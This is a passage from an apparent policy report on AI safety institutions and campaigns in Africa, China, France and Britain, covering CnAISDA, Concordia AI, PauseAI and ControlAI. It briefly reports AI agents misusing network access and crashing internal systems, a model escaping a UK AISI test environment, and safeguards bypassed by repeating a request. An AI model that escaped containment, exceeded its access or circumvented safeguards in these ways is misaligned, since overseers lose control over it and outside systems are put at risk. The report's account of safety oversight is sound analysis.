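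Her second argument is that a transparency report is useful in a country where courts, regulators and journalists can act on it, but may change nothing where those institutions are weak. Dolowitz and Marsh thought this was one of the ways policy transfer could fail. For example, an African safety institute could run excellent tests and still be unable to get a faulty product withdrawn.

Neither Orembo nor Shock dismisses the frontier risks. At the hub's launch, Shock said existential risks were important but had received far more attention than election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs in Africa (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Chinasa Okolo, who gave the keynote, criticised mainstream AI safety as too Western and asked for tests in more languages. She is also one of Abungu's co-authors on the Brookings paper, so people on the two sides have worked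 together.

The ILINA side can answer that advanced AI is a problem for Africa no matter who builds it. Wiaterek and colleagues expect its risks to harm Africa disproportionately. For instance, a country with few spare hospital beds would cope badly with an engineered pandemic, even if nobody there had used the model involved. Ignoring such risks because they sound foreign would leave Africans with no say in how others deal with them.

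The disagreement is therefore about priorities. A Kenyan regulator can refuse to approve a credit-scoring system, but it has almost no influence over how Anthropic trains its next model. That is a reason for a small public body, at least, to put deployment risks first. A programme like ILINA has a stronger case for researching catastrophic risk because it doesn't have to solve a minister's immediate problems.

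Some people would define safety even more broadly. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* includes lost jobs in outsourcing, the environmental cost of data centres, and electronic waste. Others worry about the labour and data that go into AI. Adan and colleagues, for example, called Kenya's role in the joint tests "extractive collaboration". These concerns are legitimate, but a model can be reliable and well protected against misuse even if its makers underpaid the people who labelled its training data. Labour inspectors and data protection authorities are better placed than a testing institute to deal with such problems. An institute with 20 staff can't set priorities if safety covers every bad effect of AI.

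Reliability in local languages is the most promising common ground between people who fear a biological attack and people who fear bad medical advice. Both groups should be equally worried by the safeguard failures that the Network found in its Kiswahili tests, and Kenyans are better able to investigate those failures than anyone in London.

Segun's paper favours an African institute, and so does Orembo, who would run it through the African Union because few of the continent's 54 countries could afford their own. Countries could then share the cost of testing AI in languages that cross borders, such as Kiswahili. But the institute would have no government of its own to act on its findings, and it would probably need the same foreign donors. A small unit in Nairobi serving a Kenyan regulator could be a useful trial.

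### Whose agenda

The outsiders' own statements give some support to the fear that they set Africa's agenda. ILINA wants to make governments more concerned, and a fellowship in Cape Town told potential donors that it would "Shape the African AI safety research agenda" and inform the new hub's research. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the cost at about $20,500 a fellow, with six funded so far. Fifteen fellows would be a large group in a field this small, and the subjects they choose could affect what their students and colleagues study.

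However, African researchers have used foreign money to disagree with foreign priorities. Shock made his remarks about existential risk at an event where officials from both donor countries spoke, including one from the British department that contains UK AISI. Orembo's employer received C$1.25 million from AI4D's first phase, according to AI4D, but she still criticises the agenda of the institutes that Britain and Canada helped to create. Without such grants, some of these critics might have had to leave research or leave Africa.

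This shows that the donors tolerate criticism, though perhaps only criticism they already agree with. The British official at the launch also spoke about the digital divide and violence against women. Aid agencies tend to fund work on social harms and private donors tend to fund work on catastrophic risk, so researchers in Nairobi and Cape Town can choose between foreign agendas, which is better than having only one.

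Neither kind of donor is well suited to urgent work for an African government. If the Communications Authority needs to know by next month whether a lender's chatbot misleads people in Sheng, it can't wait for Ottawa to call for proposals. Kenya could afford to fund such tests itself.

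## China's counterpart outside the Network

The Network includes Kenya, which has no institute, but not China, which has leading AI developers, state-backed laboratories that test models and a regulator with real powers. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they present as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes. It mostly deals with foreigners, while ministries and standards committees make the domestic rules.

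### From Bletchley to Paris

China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but not the Seoul Statement that led to the Network. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the Network's first meeting in San Francisco, though China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives three possible reasons for China's absence. The bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Beijing may have feared that it would found an institute and then not be invited.

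The best account of what happened inside China comes from Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of an institute at a Beijing conference, and several Chinese panellists liked it. A month later the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks they meant. Several groups then seem to have competed to become China's institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

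The new association was a coalition, so the government did not have to choose a winner. It debuted at an official side event of the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. In a document presented there, it proposed that the United Nations be the main place for negotiating AI governance, with safety institutes sharing what they learn about common risks. It also proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This second proposal was closer to the original British agenda than anything France or India said when they announced their institutes a few weeks earlier.

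The organization's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but reverses the order in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suspect this is deliberate, since the government wants to be part of the safety discussion abroad while pursuing growth at home.

### Eight members and a university phone number

CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking;
- four research organisations, namely the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
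- two bodies under the industry ministry, namely the China Center for Information Industry Development and a technical think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

No AI company is a founding member. Unlike the other founding members, the China Center for Information Industry Development has done little international work on AI. It may be there to provide administrative support or to represent economic development interests.

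Nobody has publicly named a director of the association. At its launch, its website listed ten experts without their roles and gave Tsinghua University's address and telephone number. The most prominent figures are also from Tsinghua. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI could eliminate humanity if people did nothing about it. Xue Lan, who runs the university's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, does not appear on the website but announced the association in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper.

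In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English, which is odd for an organization meant to work in China. Fu said the association had government support, but it was unclear which department provided it.

Little seems to have changed since. In July 2026 the association held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on testing and standards for frontier AI. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that three of the four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua, and still describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network". Speakers presented technical work by the association's members. Yao reported on his Tsinghua team's safety benchmarks and automated tests of frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai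 laboratory described a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety practices are.

So the association itself looks a lot like isomorphic mimicry, but its members don't. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory had all tested models for safety before the launch, including whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Some tests covered output that might harm China's image, and Singer and colleagues warn that the tests' quality is sometimes unclear. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that the Shanghai laboratory has also used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. China could therefore borrow British methods without joining the Network.

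### Who makes the rules at home

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has far more power over developers than CnAISDA does. Since 2023 China has required providers of generative AI to carry out security assessments, at first mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of chatbots' answers. The rules have since moved closer to the risks that worry UK AISI. In May 2026 the regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. In September a senior official at the regulator warned about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside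 systems.

Much of the detail comes from TC260, the national committee for information security standards. Its priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails and a way to grade the security of AI applications, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards when the committee's working group on AI safety met in Shanghai in May. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents.

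TC260 also issues a general framework for AI safety. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's national computer emergency team coordinated the second version under the internet regulator's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies. CnAISDA's members may well have contributed to the framework or the standards, but they did not need the association to do so.

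There is some evidence that the experts behind CnAISDA influence the leadership. In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, the party's Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues read this as a sign that the group may be shaping official thinking. The timing is consistent with that reading, but it doesn't show that the association influenced the Politburo. Xue had chaired the advisory body that wrote China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which already included keeping AI under human control.

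### Seventeen companies

Chinese companies' main safety promises also originated outside CnAISDA, though one of its members is involved in them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, developers from several countries pledged to write safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign there, and 01.AI and MiniMax followed in Paris. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, has a domestic version of the pledge. By June 2025, 17 companies had signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

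Few Chinese companies signed the foreign document, but many accepted a similar one from an organisation close to their own ministry, which is a good example of policy transfer. Signing is weak evidence that a company has changed its behaviour, though, and outsiders have trouble checking. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* found that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Chinese law requires them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

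Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), also describes a company's attempt to disclose more. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published a list of the software flaws its GLM-5.3 model had found and claimed that all of them were already public. It later took the list down and said future findings would go through state databases. The technical papers Colville read describe agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems, but none describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or harming an outside organisation. Perhaps no agent has, but nobody outside the companies and the government could confirm that.

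### Contact with other institutes

CnAISDA was set up to be the point of contact for foreign institutes, but joint projects arranged through it are hard to find. UK AISI had approached Chinese organisations before the Paris launch, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming. More than 70 people attended the July 2026 meeting in Shanghai, including some from the British, American, Singaporean, South Korean and Indian delegations to the World AI Conference. The organisers did not say whether any of them worked for a safety institute.

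UK AISI can study Chinese models without CnAISDA's help, because companies publish many of them as open weights. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that UK AISI found that simply repeating a request could get past a DeepSeek model's safeguards on cybersecurity. In August 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got out of one of UK AISI's test environments. Both findings would be useful to Chinese regulators, and a working link between the institutes would be a sensible way to share them.

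American rules make contact harder. The Commerce Department has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, so an American institute would have to be careful about what it shared with an association that includes BAAI.

The most important talks between the United States and China have bypassed the institutes. In 2024 American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland to discuss AI risks. People who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring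 of 2026.

On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said that an AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, The Straits Times reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. After Trump met Xi Jinping days later, the White House announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that neither side agreed to slow development. The announcements gave CnAISDA no role, but its experts could still advise the Chinese negotiators on technical questions, such as what counts as an incident.

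China has also started its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, founded it in Shanghai in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). *China Plants The Flag* also names Kenya as a founder, which would make it a member of both the new organisation and the Network. The organisation focuses more on developing countries' access to AI than on testing frontier models, so it is not a direct rival to the Network. But China can offer the organisation's members training places and open-weight models, which a small African government may find more useful than guidance on evaluation.

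### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the best-known Chinese group outside government working on catastrophic AI risk. Brian Tse, a former investment banker at J.P. Morgan, founded it and runs it from offices in Beijing and Singapore. It calls itself a social enterprise, which in China describes a purpose more than a legal form, since such groups can register as companies or non-profits. The label also does not show how much of its income comes from clients and how much from donors.

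The source of the money matters more in China than in most of the countries covered so far. A foreign donor could not simply send a grant to a few worried students in Beijing, as one could in Nairobi. Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign charity or foundation that wants to work on the mainland must either register an office with the public security authorities, with an approved Chinese body as its sponsor, or file temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Chinese organisations may not take money for mainland work from a foreign group that has done neither. The law also forbids foreign groups to engage in or fund political activities.

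A group that wants to reduce catastrophic risk under these conditions has good reason to avoid protest and make itself useful to officials and companies. According to *Brian Tse*, his profile at the British research centre GovAI, Tse advises the World AI Conference on governance, sits on the safety committee of the industry alliance that produced the 17 companies' commitments, and serves as an expert for a national think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. These posts give him access that few campaigners anywhere have, and he could lose it if Concordia offends the companies or the government.

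Even so, Concordia publishes unflattering findings about the industry. In May 2026 its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models independently, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the platform's risk measures had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, also covers draft laws, company policies and the talks with Washington. It appeared about every two weeks in the autumn. Concordia published its annual report on the state of AI safety in China in July.

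The newsletter is in English, so much of Concordia's published work, like CnAISDA's website, is for foreigners. In October 2026 Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed its staff on China's approach to safety. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that they discussed whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. A month earlier, the Chinese foreign ministry had called an American proposal to pace AI development "fearmongering". Concordia evidently has some freedom to discuss abroad what its government rejects in public, though the trip doesn't show that it could campaign in Beijing for a slowdown.

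### Standing without a seat

Being outside the Network has probably done China's AI safety experts little harm at home. Yao had received a public letter of praise from Xi before CnAISDA existed. They also have their own foreign contacts. Xue spoke about existential risk at a meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026, and Yao signed a joint declaration with Yoshua Bengio and other Western scientists in London soon afterwards, according to the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences' *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

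Membership would not have given them early access to American models either. The Network may be losing more from their absence than they are. It writes guidance on testing advanced AI without the participation of China, one of the two countries that make most of it, and Chinese companies are more likely to follow tests that their own standards committee has adopted.

Influence that rests on experts' standing is hard for outsiders to check. A British committee can question UK AISI's directors and publish their answers, but when Xue advises the State Council, outsiders can't see whether he warns about a particular model or whether anyone listens. The experts' influence also depends on staying in favour. If the leadership lost interest in catastrophic risk, CAICT would still have its ministry and TC260 would still write standards, but CnAISDA has no known budget or staff of its own to keep it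 going.

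## PauseAI and ControlAI as campaigns that open national branches

PauseAI and ControlAI work mostly in countries where people can march and lobby freely, unlike Concordia AI, which avoids protest because it has little choice in China. Both campaigns want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in all areas and that people may be unable to control. PauseAI recruits volunteers into national chapters that share a name, while ControlAI relies mainly on paid staff who talk to legislators one at a time.

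### A Dutch foundation

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 with a server on Discord, a chat service. The movement wants companies to pause work on the most powerful AI systems until countries have agreed on binding safety rules.

In an early online discussion, *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, the founder wrote that the group needed a legal entity to receive money, and probably several, because hiring people abroad would otherwise be complicated. He preferred the Netherlands because he lived there and other campaigns, such as Greenpeace, had their headquarters there. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the foundation, Stichting PauseAI, to 13 February 2024. The foundation has Dutch charity status, so donations are tax-deductible. Dutch foundations can't have members, so anyone who wants legal membership has to join a national association, such as the French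 one.

PauseAI spread from a country other than Britain or America, but its biggest protests have been in London, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have offices.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. Even supporters confuse the two. In *Best way to start a local group*, a volunteer describes applying to start a chapter of PauseAI US, believing it was part of PauseAI. PauseAI has itself listed Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, among its national leads.

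### How a chapter starts

A PauseAI chapter usually begins as a chat group. PauseAI advises new organisers to open one on WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal, post the invitation link on Discord, and find a partner to share the work. It then suggests holding a monthly social event and choosing something to do together, such as handing out flyers or writing to politicians. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to the chapter's city to help with the first event.

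Under the charter that PauseAI Global (2026) adopted in March, the group needs approval from the national chapter or the international organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. To become a chapter, it also needs formal leaders, approved founding documents, a signed memorandum of understanding and a minimum programme of activity. PauseAI explains that if a chapter falls below that minimum for three months without explanation, the organising director gets in touch, and the chapter may go back to being an informal community. Setting up a legal entity is the last step and is optional, but a chapter needs one to employ people or hold money in its own name.

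PauseAI's international body runs the newsletter and the Discord server, and inducts new volunteers. It also gives small grants for national activities, though PauseAI encourages national groups to raise their own money. It supplies a tool that lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute. It pays the chapter's director in countries it considers especially important. Elsewhere, according to PauseAI, chapter leaders are volunteers or work for the chapter.

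Chapters choose their own campaigns, lobby their own politicians and can add to the shared positions, but they may not contradict those positions, the core values or the code of conduct. The international body licenses the name to chapters and can revoke the license. It is also arranging to control their web domains and social media accounts. Its communications director handles important press requests, including national ones.

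PauseAI calls this a federation, but the centre has a lot of power. It has good reason to, since one group that endorsed violence could discredit all the others. But a chapter that came to think a pause was the wrong demand for its country would probably have to leave and give up its name.

### Members, volunteers and marchers

In June 2026 PauseAI had more than 15 national groups and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, but it had no organised presence in Asia. It had coordinated protests in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo before the Paris summit of February 2025, but a one-day protest is much easier to arrange than a chapter.

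PauseAI says its community numbers in the thousands, but that probably includes many people who have only joined the chat server, which is free and requires no commitment. PauseAI's first coordinated campaign, before the Indian AI summit of early 2026, involved 12 chapters and produced thousands of petition signatures and thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. Sending an email took only a little more effort than signing the petition, because a tool drafted the emails. Before PauseAI introduced that tool, it could not count the participants in its campaigns.

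The number of committed people is much smaller. About 80 people from 15 countries attended PauseAI's training conference in Brussels in February 2026. The same month, a march in London drew about 300 people, and PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest so far. Other organisers of the march were more concerned about present-day harms from AI, so some of the 300 did not come to call for a pause. PauseAI says they came to accept the idea at a meeting afterwards.

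PauseAI has given no total for paying members. The clearest figure comes from France, where the chapter has more than 100.

### Pause IA in France

PauseAI's French chapter, Pause IA, is a non-profit association in Paris. Its best-known organiser is Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who also worked in finance. He worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay, mostly building the French chapter. At the end of 2025 he became chief executive of the international body, and Clémence Peyrot now runs Pause IA.

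The French association has its own governance, but its director also reports to PauseAI's international organising director, according to the 2025 job advertisement *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*. PauseAI also expected the successful candidate to fit into the association's existing structure. This could cause trouble if the association's members and the international body disagreed about strategy.

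PauseAI describes Pause IA as its first self-sustaining chapter. Pause IA has staff on its own payroll and started ten local groups between December 2025 and June 2026. Membership fees can't be paying for much of this, since 100 members giving €100 each a year would raise €10,000, well short of one full-time salary. The rest must come from donations or grants, and it isn't clear how much of that money comes from France.

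Pause IA has had the most success with the press. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* counts about 30 articles on its protests in French publications, along with television appearances and podcast episodes, many of which passed 100,000 views. In 2026 Pause IA joined an international campaign that used fear of job losses to start a conversation about catastrophic risk. *Le Monde* covered its public survey, and *Le Nouvel Obs* ran an opinion piece. The association also held demonstrations in three cities, recruited six partner organisations and collected more than 70 personal accounts from the public. Supporters sent decision-makers an estimated 1,000 emails.

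Its political contacts are harder to measure because there is no count of the deputies and senators it has met, whereas the German chapter reports meeting more than 40 members of the Bundestag. It also asked candidates in the municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety. This drew national press coverage, although mayors have almost no say over how companies train frontier models.

Pause IA also tried to influence France's presidency of the G7. It found the official statements from the June 2026 Evian summit very disappointing on safety, but welcomed a meeting there between the governments and the heads of American AI companies. ChannelNews' *Pause IA salue la prise de conscience par le G7 des risques* (2026) reports that the group called on France to secure international cooperation before its presidency ends in December. President Macron had reportedly promised a platform for some democracies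 to define common standards. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model is a more likely cause of these moves than lobbying by a small association.

Pause IA organised a march in Paris on 14 November to call for a treaty to stop the race to build more powerful AI. Its partner was Stop The AI Race, a movement founded by Michael Trazzi, which held its main rally in San Francisco the same day. The Paris route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro, four days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to attend a summit in Shenzhen. Pause IA presented the march as the first of its size on the subject in France, according to Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*.

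About 100 people came to the Paris march, by Peyrot's own count. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* puts the San Francisco rally at about 150, so Paris did well for a city home to none of the companies the movement most wants to stop. The march was still tiny by French standards. Linternaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026) reported that the authorities expected between 30,000 and 60,000 protesters in Paris that day, most of them there for other causes.

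### ControlAI's five steps

ControlAI began briefing British legislators in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, describes a method with five steps:

1. Staff write to legislators they don't know and ask for a meeting.
2. They explain why AI could cause human extinction, in person or online.
3. They ask the legislator to sign a short statement.
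4. They ask the legislator to speak publicly about the risk.
5. They help supporters to raise it in Parliament, for example through a debate or an amendment.

By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed, 93 of them in Westminster and 32 in the United Kingdom's devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, had signed.

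About 48.5% of the legislators who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. This is a very good rate for a cold approach, but ControlAI had held only a little over 160 meetings, which would yield about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so legislators probably signed by email or before their meeting began. Some were responding to emails from constituents, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures.

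lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff helped to found, and discloses the conflict of interest. The article concludes that ControlAI has been among the fastest British campaigns at recruiting legislators. At about 94 a year, it edges past the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership and signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. But the People's Pledge figure counts only MPs, whereas ControlAI's includes peers and devolved legislators. On MPs alone, ControlAI got about half as many in 16 months. It did start with a much less familiar issue, a smaller team than some of its rivals and no famous backers.

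Recruitment also seems to have slowed. ControlAI already had more than 100 supporters in December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. It had added about 25 by May, and Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) still put the figure at "more than 125" at the end of July. The staff may have run out of legislators who were easy to persuade, or moved on to the later steps.

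Those later steps have produced some results. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, which would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. It is a private member's bill, proposed by a backbencher rather than the government, and such bills rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

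The 125 signatories would not necessarily vote for that bill. The statement they signed calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it doesn't ask for a ban. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed that success for her would include large investments in Britain's own AI capabilities. ControlAI opposes only superintelligence, so this is compatible with its aims, but its supporters clearly have their own reasons for signing.

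### One employee per country

ControlAI now also works in the United States, Canada and Germany, and plans to expand to the remaining G7 countries, France, Italy and Japan. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, puts the whole team at fewer than 15 people, so the foreign operations are very small.

| Country | Staff who brief legislators | Legislators reached | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
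| United Kingdom | About 3 | Over 160 meetings | 125 supporters by May 2026, two debates, an amendment and a bill |
| Canada | 1 | About 100 in nine months | Hearings in Parliament; a statement signed by MPs and senators |
| United States | Just over 1 | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices | A draft bill shared with congressional offices |
| Germany | 1 | Over 100 together with Canada by March 2026 | None reported |

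Canada probably accounts for most of the combined figure for Canada and Germany, since ControlAI's Canadian employee had met about 100 legislators by May. PauseAI's German chapter, which relies mainly on volunteers, may therefore have briefed at least as many members of the Bundestag as ControlAI's paid employee in Germany. The chapter also collected signatures from 152 professors on a statement asking the government to support "red lines" for AI.

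ControlAI has had its best result abroad in Canada. Miotti, who runs it, says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Legislators may have been ready to listen anyway, because Canada has prominent AI researchers and its own campaign group, AI Governance and Safety Canada. But one employee reached 100 legislators in nine months, which shows that the first two steps of the method work outside Britain. The third step has also worked, judging by the number of parties represented on the Canadian statement, which AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* describes as multipartisan.

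In the United States, ControlAI has concentrated on a draft bill to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has shared the draft with offices in both parties. Congressional staff often meet lobbyists without committing their member to anything, so the 90 offices are weaker evidence than the Canadian signatures.

### Who pays

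PauseAI spent less than $600,000 worldwide between its founding and June 2026, or roughly $200,000 a year. That is a tiny fraction of what philanthropists give to AI safety. In June it warned that its money would last only until October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences, and about $1 million a year to hire more organisers and expand into Asia. The November marches showed that its French chapter was still active, but not whether the international body had secured the funding it needed, since a chapter with its own money and volunteers can outlast that body for a while.

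ControlAI has more money than PauseAI, but how much more is uncertain. If it employed 12 people at an average cost of £60,000, it would spend £720,000 a year on staff, more than PauseAI spent in its first three years. Particle.news' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI* names Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, as one of its backers but does not give an amount.

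These figures are too incomplete to work out what share of either organisation's income comes from abroad, but it is clearer who employs the branches' staff. ControlAI's employees in Canada and Germany work for an organisation that began in Britain, so their jobs depend on its donors, wherever those donors live. Pause IA pays its own staff, but the international body pays the directors of some other chapters. Chapters run entirely by volunteers have the least foreign money and usually the least money overall.

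### Whether legislators need a movement behind them

PauseAI and ControlAI disagree about what stops politicians from acting. ControlAI thinks most of them haven't heard the case for it. Miotti says its staff often meet legislators who know nothing about superintelligence and win their support by the end of the meeting. If so, a few well-prepared people can change a country's politics quickly, without waiting for public opinion.

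PauseAI thinks that a legislator can accept the whole argument and still do nothing, because speaking up is politically risky and voters don't reward it. At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the organisers but said she needed to see more public support. On this view, a chapter's job is to show her that enough of her voters care.

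Each has some evidence on its side.

| | PauseAI | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Paying members | Over 100 in France; no total elsewhere | No membership figures |
| Looser supporters | About 200 volunteer applications a month; thousands of petition signatures | Over 200,000 on its mailing list, about a quarter in Britain and the rest in the United States |
| Largest protest | About 300 people, jointly with other groups | Not its main method |
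| Access to legislators | Over 40 members of the Bundestag briefed; 8 members of the European Parliament at its conference | 279 legislators briefed by March 2026 |
| Furthest result in a legislature | A suggestion by an EU legislator to extend the code of practice for large models | A private member's bill in Britain |

ControlAI is clearly ahead at getting legislators' signatures, and its experience suggests that mass emails add little at that stage. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to win five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Three employees won most of the rest through meetings.

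That comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI, which is more concerned with what happens after a legislator signs a statement. Ministers control most of what Parliament passes, and ControlAI has hardly met any. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department that contains UK AISI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Backbenchers can't overcome this imbalance by signing a statement, but they might if their voters were complaining loudly.

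The most successful campaign in lgonza's comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, won support from both voters and legislators. It got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs in favour of a climate law, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act about three and a half years after the campaign began. A small group with a newer cause can't expect the same result, because Friends of the Earth was already large and well known, and people had heard of climate change. Still, the campaign suggests that ControlAI will need more voters behind it and that PauseAI will need more meetings with legislators.

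Both campaigns seem to be drawing that conclusion themselves. ControlAI is starting local groups, and PauseAI wants to hire a policy director and senior lobbyists if it can raise the money.

### Are these imported campaigns?

An opponent in Paris or Ottawa could say that foreigners wrote a campaign's message, pay for much of its work and use local people as a front. PauseAI worries about this kind of attack. It has noticed that parts of the AI industry portray opponents of data centres as people planted by foreigners, and it tries to stay respectable partly for that reason.

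The branches largely import their wording. The Canadian statement and the British amendment define superintelligence in identical words, as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The witnesses Miotti lists from the Canadian hearings include two people from ControlAI and others from two American organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Pause IA demands a pause and a treaty, as every other chapter does. Its biggest march was one of about 20 rallies that an outside movement coordinated on the same day.

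The people involved are also local. French people run Pause IA, pay its fees and made up the crowd it brought to the embassies. Canadian MPs and senators signed the statement and will have to defend it to Canadian voters. National chapters can also influence each other and the international body. Pause IA turned its campaign for the G7 summit into a kit for other chapters, and the international body chose the head of its French chapter as its chief executive.

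That reply depends on how much support the campaigns have, and they have done much better with legislators than with members. The about 46 British MPs who have signed are a noticeable minority of the House of Commons, even if most have done little else. A hundred paying members in a country of nearly 70 million people are enough to run an association but too few to worry a minister. Pause IA has journalists' attention, but this brings in members only if people who see Fournes on television then join, and so far few of them have.

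If foreign support stopped, Pause IA would probably survive as a smaller group of volunteers, since its members have their own association and know how to organise a march. ControlAI's Canadian branch would have more trouble because its briefings for MPs and senators depend on one employee, though a few of those politicians might keep raising the subject.

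## Locally founded groups and their foreign funders

PauseAI and ControlAI take an existing campaign into new countries. Other groups were founded locally, with their own names and aims, but many depend on a handful of foreign donors. Two of the locally founded groups, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) and SaferAI, both French, have each won work from the European Union's AI Office. The British government has also paid SaferAI to review UK AISI's methods.

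### Where the money starts

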